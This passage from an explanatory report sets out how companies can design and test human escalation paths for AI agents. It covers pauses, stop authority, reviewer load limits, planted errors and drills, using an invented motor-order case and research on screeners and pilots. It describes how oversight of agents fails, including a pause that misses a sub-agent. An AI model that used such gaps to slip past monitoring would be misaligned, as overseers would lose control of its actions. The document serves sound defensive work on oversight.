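The first unwanted order, placed at 18:00, would then be cancelled at 18:19, a minute before it became final. The software would cancel later orders in the same way. A manager who took 42 minutes to respond would find an order book full of motors that nobody wanted, but the supplier would not have to pay for any of the excess copper.

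The rule would not require an AI monitor to understand why the orders were growing. It would sometimes cancel orders for copper that the supplier needed, and buying it again might cost more or delay production. If copper were so scarce that the supplier might not be able to replace it, cancelling could do as much harm as waiting, and the supplier would need someone on duty who could decide within 19 minutes.

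## How can an escalation path be designed and tested before a crisis?

The supplier's software can cancel unwanted copper after 19 minutes only if someone has found out beforehand that the merchant's limit is 20. Much of an escalation path consists of facts and decisions like this, which a company can settle before anything goes wrong. A procedure for doing so has seven steps:

1. Estimate the time available for each kind of failure.
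2. Sort the agents' actions by how fast they can do harm and whether anyone can undo them.
3. Decide which actions to block outright, which to pause automatically and which to send to a person.
4. Limit each reviewer's load, and decide what happens when the calls exceed it.
5. Write the message that the overseer will see.
6. Name who may stop what.
7. Rehearse.

Reid and colleagues propose several of these steps as controls against "oversight saturation", in which agents are too fast and too numerous for people to review their actions. They warn that saturation can set in long before any particular failure gets past review. The table shows four of their controls and the source of the evidence for each.

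| Control | What the company does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity threshold | Caps the reviews per person, and slows or pauses agents above the cap | Proposed for agents. Airport screeners already work under a time limit |
| Seeded errors | Plants known faults among real requests and counts how many the reviewers catch | Tested with people approving a coding agent's commands, and on a large scale with airport screeners |
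| Authority to stop and roll back | Lets reviewers pause work, withdraw an agent's access and undo actions that are not yet final | Proposed. Support comes from incidents such as Knight Capital's |
| Decisions kept for people | Reserves a share of the work for reviewers to do themselves | Proposed for agents. A flight-simulator experiment tested a similar idea |

### What to block, pause or send to a person

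The purchasing firm could begin with three things that might go wrong. The case is invented, including the figures for the payment and the wrong motors.

| Failure | Time available | Time a person needs | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a fraudulent invoice | Seconds | 11 minutes or more | Block payments to new accounts until a second person confirms them |
| An order keeps growing | 18 minutes | 11 minutes with a trained manager on duty, 42 with a manager at dinner | Pause automatically, then call the manager |
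| The agent orders the wrong type of motor | Three days, until the supplier starts work | An hour | Send the order to a person for review |

Leaving the growing order to a person is not reliably safe. Although 11 minutes is less than 18, the firm can count on an 11-minute response only when a trained manager is on duty, so it should plan for the slower response. Pausing one order on a Friday evening also does little harm.

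No such list will be complete. Sorting by action gives some protection against unforeseen failures, because an unrecoverable payment is dangerous whether the cause is fraud, a misread number or a fault in the model.

Overseers may disagree about which actions are dangerous. Turan had an AI model label 125 coding actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The "pragmatic" reviewer labeled 87 safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. The reviewers were simulated, so real people may disagree more or less than these did. A company with several overseers should agree in writing on how to handle borderline cases, or the outcome will depend on who is on duty.

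Turan also assigned a penalty of 50 for letting through an action that the system should have blocked, and a penalty of 1 for an unnecessary review. The policy with the lowest total penalty was to send almost everything to a person, but the calculation doesn't account for limits on the reviewer's attention.

### How much one reviewer can handle

The European Union limits the load on airport security screeners by letting them inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, which adds that little is known about how their performance changes over that time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, by 2% at first and then faster. The 20-minute rule is therefore a reasonable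 precaution, but the number shouldn't be applied to people who review agents, because their work is quite different.

A company could instead measure its own limit. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how many requests each reviewer approves per hour, how long they spend on each, how long requests have been waiting, how often reviewers overrule the agent and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. The last measure is the most direct, because a reviewer who speeds up may have become more skilled or less careful. When the load exceeds the limit, the company can slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also proposes rotating reviewers and training them to recognise their own fatigue.

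A manager may be able to handle only one urgent call at a time. Suppose two calls reach the manager on duty at once, and each must be resolved within 18 minutes. The manager finishes the first after 10 minutes. The second takes another 7.5 minutes to understand, decide and act on, and the command takes one more minute to work, so the second call is resolved after 18.5 minutes, half a minute too late. The firm therefore needs a rule that passes a second urgent call to someone else or pauses the agents involved, even if the manager has no other calls that week.

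### The message and who may act on it

The firm can write most of the alert in advance and let software fill in the numbers. For the motor order, it might look like this:

> The motor order was paused at 18:03. It changed twice in two minutes, but it normally changes once a week. We ordered 550 motors, but the supplier has confirmed 1,450. Our agent has stopped. The supplier's agents are still running. The first copper order becomes final at 18:20. You can cancel it by calling the supplier's duty manager.

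The manager can see from the message how long they have and what the pause has not stopped. But the firm could include the copper deadline and the duty manager's number only if the supplier had shared them beforehand.

The firm can test the message by showing it to a colleague who has never heard of the problem and asking what has happened and what to do next. Reid and colleagues recommend a longer version of this test, in which reviewers reconstruct completed work from its records. The firm measures how accurate they are, how long they take, which handoffs between agents they miss and how confident they feel. A reviewer who is confident and wrong is especially dangerous in an emergency because they will probably act without checking.

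Each agent also needs a named person who may stop it, a deputy, and a stop command that works from anywhere. Reid and colleagues would let reviewers withdraw an agent's access to its tools, return the work to manual control, and roll back staged actions, which are those the agent has prepared but not yet made final. Reviewers can roll back actions this way only if the company builds in a staging step. For example, the supplier could hold its copper orders for 15 minutes before sending them to the merchant, which would give its manager more time to cancel them.

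### Planting errors to test reviewers

Reviewers of AI agents and airport screeners both look for something dangerous that almost never appears. People are far more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did.

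Many airports therefore test screeners with fake threats. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it and immediately reveals the test. The screener then has to examine the bag again without the fake item.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined how well these tests measure a screener's ability. They analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport had also run almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners who were better at spotting the projected images were also more likely to catch the real items, so the scores are useful. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower share than of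 the fake ones. A company that treats its reviewers' score on seeded errors as their score on real dangers will probably overestimate how many real dangers they catch.

Measuring one person's skill reliably also takes many test images. When the images were reasonably difficult, each screener needed about 100 for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. As scores rose over the years, the number needed reached as high as 189. Scores may have risen because the screeners became more skilled or because they started to recognise the images.

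An overseer who reviews 50 requests a day, 3% of them fake, would need about 67 working days to see 100 fake ones. That is practical for someone who approves agents' actions all day. A purchasing manager who gets two urgent calls a year would never reach 100, so the firm has to rely on occasional drills, which provide much weaker evidence of the manager's ability.

Planting errors may also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search screens full of letters for a rare T or O. In an experiment with 32 students, adding screens with known targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms. Eye tracking suggested that the students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often.

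But when the researchers planted only one of the two letters in another experiment, students became no better at finding the other. A company that plants only destructive commands might likewise train its reviewers to notice deletions but not mismatched totals.

Planted targets worked less well in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), which tested whether one person who also saw many planted targets could do better than two people who checked every image independently. Volunteers searched for letters or for shapes resembling tumours. With the shapes, planted targets increased both correct detections and false alarms, but there was no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from non-targets. In the letter task, people who saw planted targets took 22.8 seconds to decide that no target was present, compared with 13.5 seconds under double checking.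 A company with time to spare might therefore do as well with a second reviewer as with planted errors, although a second reviewer would not reveal how many errors both reviewers miss.

The type of feedback also matters. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which people missed more rare targets when they were told after every image whether they had been right. Being told repeatedly that nothing was there apparently made them more willing to give that answer. A company could reveal its planted errors immediately without also announcing every false alarm.

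Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying past near misses to two groups of reviewers, one with plenty of time and one during a normal day's work. If the unhurried group catches 18 out of 20 and the busy group catches nine, workload is probably a bigger problem than the reviewers' knowledge.

When a test plants actions in a live system, reviewers will approve some of them, as most of Anthropic's testers did. The software therefore has to make sure that a planted command does nothing when someone approves it.

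### Practice by hand and practice under surprise

Occasionally doing an automated task themselves can help people monitor it. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people steer and manage fuel in a flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants also had to notice when the automation failed, over three half-hour sessions. Everyone was poor at noticing failures for the first 40 minutes.

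One group then took manual control of the engine task for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been missing too many failures did so, and other participants left the task automated throughout. After the automation resumed, both groups that had used manual control detected significantly more failures than before. This gain was measured within the same experiment, so we can't tell from it how long the effect lasts or whether monthly practice would be enough.

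The firm could apply the idea by having the manager personally place one of the roughly four motor orders each month. This would take little time, and the manager would know the usual total when an alert arrived. It fits Reid and colleagues' proposal to keep some decisions for people.

Practice should also vary. Dutch researchers gave 20 airline pilots about half an hour of practice with engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft. Ten knew in advance what would fail and repeated the same exercises. The other ten practised the failures in mixed order, with changing winds and timing, and at first knew only that something would go wrong.

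All the pilots then faced a harder flight, in which one engine gradually lost power and the rudder became mostly ineffective. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten who had repeated the same exercises. The varied group had taken longer to identify failures during practice, so a company that judges drills by how smoothly they go might choose the less useful kind.

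Both groups also faced an unrelated problem, a speed indicator that read too low, and there was no significant difference between them. The groups were small and took the tests soon after practising. The results suggest that varied practice helps people recognise a familiar principle in a new situation, but not that it helps with every surprise.

### The completed motor order

The value of these preparations depends on how fast the loss grows. In the version of the motor order where the loss doubles every two minutes, it is $1,000 at the first sign of trouble. If the trained manager's response takes effect after 11 minutes (5.5 doublings), the firm loses $1,000 × 2^5.5, or about $45,000. If software pauses the loop after one minute, the loss stops at $1,000 × 2^0.5, or about $1,400. The manager can then spend 11 minutes or 42 on the problem without adding to the loss, if the paused state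 is safe.

Training can't reduce the loss as much as the pause does. Cutting the manager's response time from 11 minutes to 9 would halve the loss to about $23,000, but that is still 16 times the loss with the pause.

This assumes that the pause stops the loss from growing. Suppose the firm's agent has handed the order to a sub-agent, which keeps sending new totals after the main agent stops. The table shows what happens if nothing else changes, and if the manager takes longer because the screen shows the agent as paused.

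| Situation | Manager's response takes effect after | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic pause | 11 minutes | $45,000 |
| Working pause after one minute | 11 minutes | $1,400 |
| Pause that misses the sub-agent | 11 minutes | $45,000 |
| Pause that misses the sub-agent, with a manager who believes it worked | 20 minutes | $1.02 million |

A pause that fails unnoticed can be worse than no pause, because people who believe the agent has stopped see no reason to hurry. The alert should include a number that would keep changing if the pause had failed, such as the supplier's latest total. During a test, the firm should check that new orders have stopped reaching the supplier, not just that its own screen shows the agent as stopped.

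### Rehearsing a crisis that has never happened

A company can rehearse the exact motor order scenario only if someone has thought of it. If no one has, it can inject simpler faults and observe how the agents respond. Reid and colleagues list missing sub-agents, late replies, garbled messages and tools that return contradictory results. The test should show whether the system contains the fault, recovers from it or makes it worse. Reid and colleagues recommend starting in an isolated copy with few agents and a limited set of actions, then making the test more realistic. The test also has to run for many rounds because harm from interactions can take time to build up, and a test of the motor order that ended after the first message would have recorded an ordinary sale.

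People can rehearse their response to a symptom even if they cannot predict its cause. Two companies' totals might disagree because an agent misread a number, processed a message twice or missed a cancellation. In each case, the manager would pause the order, compare the totals and call the supplier. A drill that uses a duplicated message would therefore also prepare the manager for a misread number, much as varied practice helped the pilots with a new combination of failures.

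Drills are most informative about the parts of a response that don't depend on what caused the crisis. They can show whether an alert reaches the right phone on a Friday evening, whether a pause stops every sub-agent and whether the supplier's duty manager answers. Unannounced drills can also provide a realistic response time to replace the invented figure of 11 minutes.

Drills provide much less evidence about how often a response will succeed. If a firm ran 20 drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence, since 0.86^20 is about 0.05). Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 successful drills in a row. Even then, the figure would apply only to crises that resemble the drills.

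Simulations of the agents have a similar limit. Reid and colleagues note that the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents, that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, and that agents adapt to one another. They see a wide gap between what current tests cover and what happens in real use. When the agents belong to different companies, the firm cannot include the other company's real agent without that company's cooperation. A stand-in built by the firm would probably interpret the order total the way the firm intended.

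A failed drill is more conclusive than a successful one. If the manager calls the supplier at 18:15 on a Friday and nobody answers, the firm knows its plan will fail in any evening crisis that requires the supplier to act.
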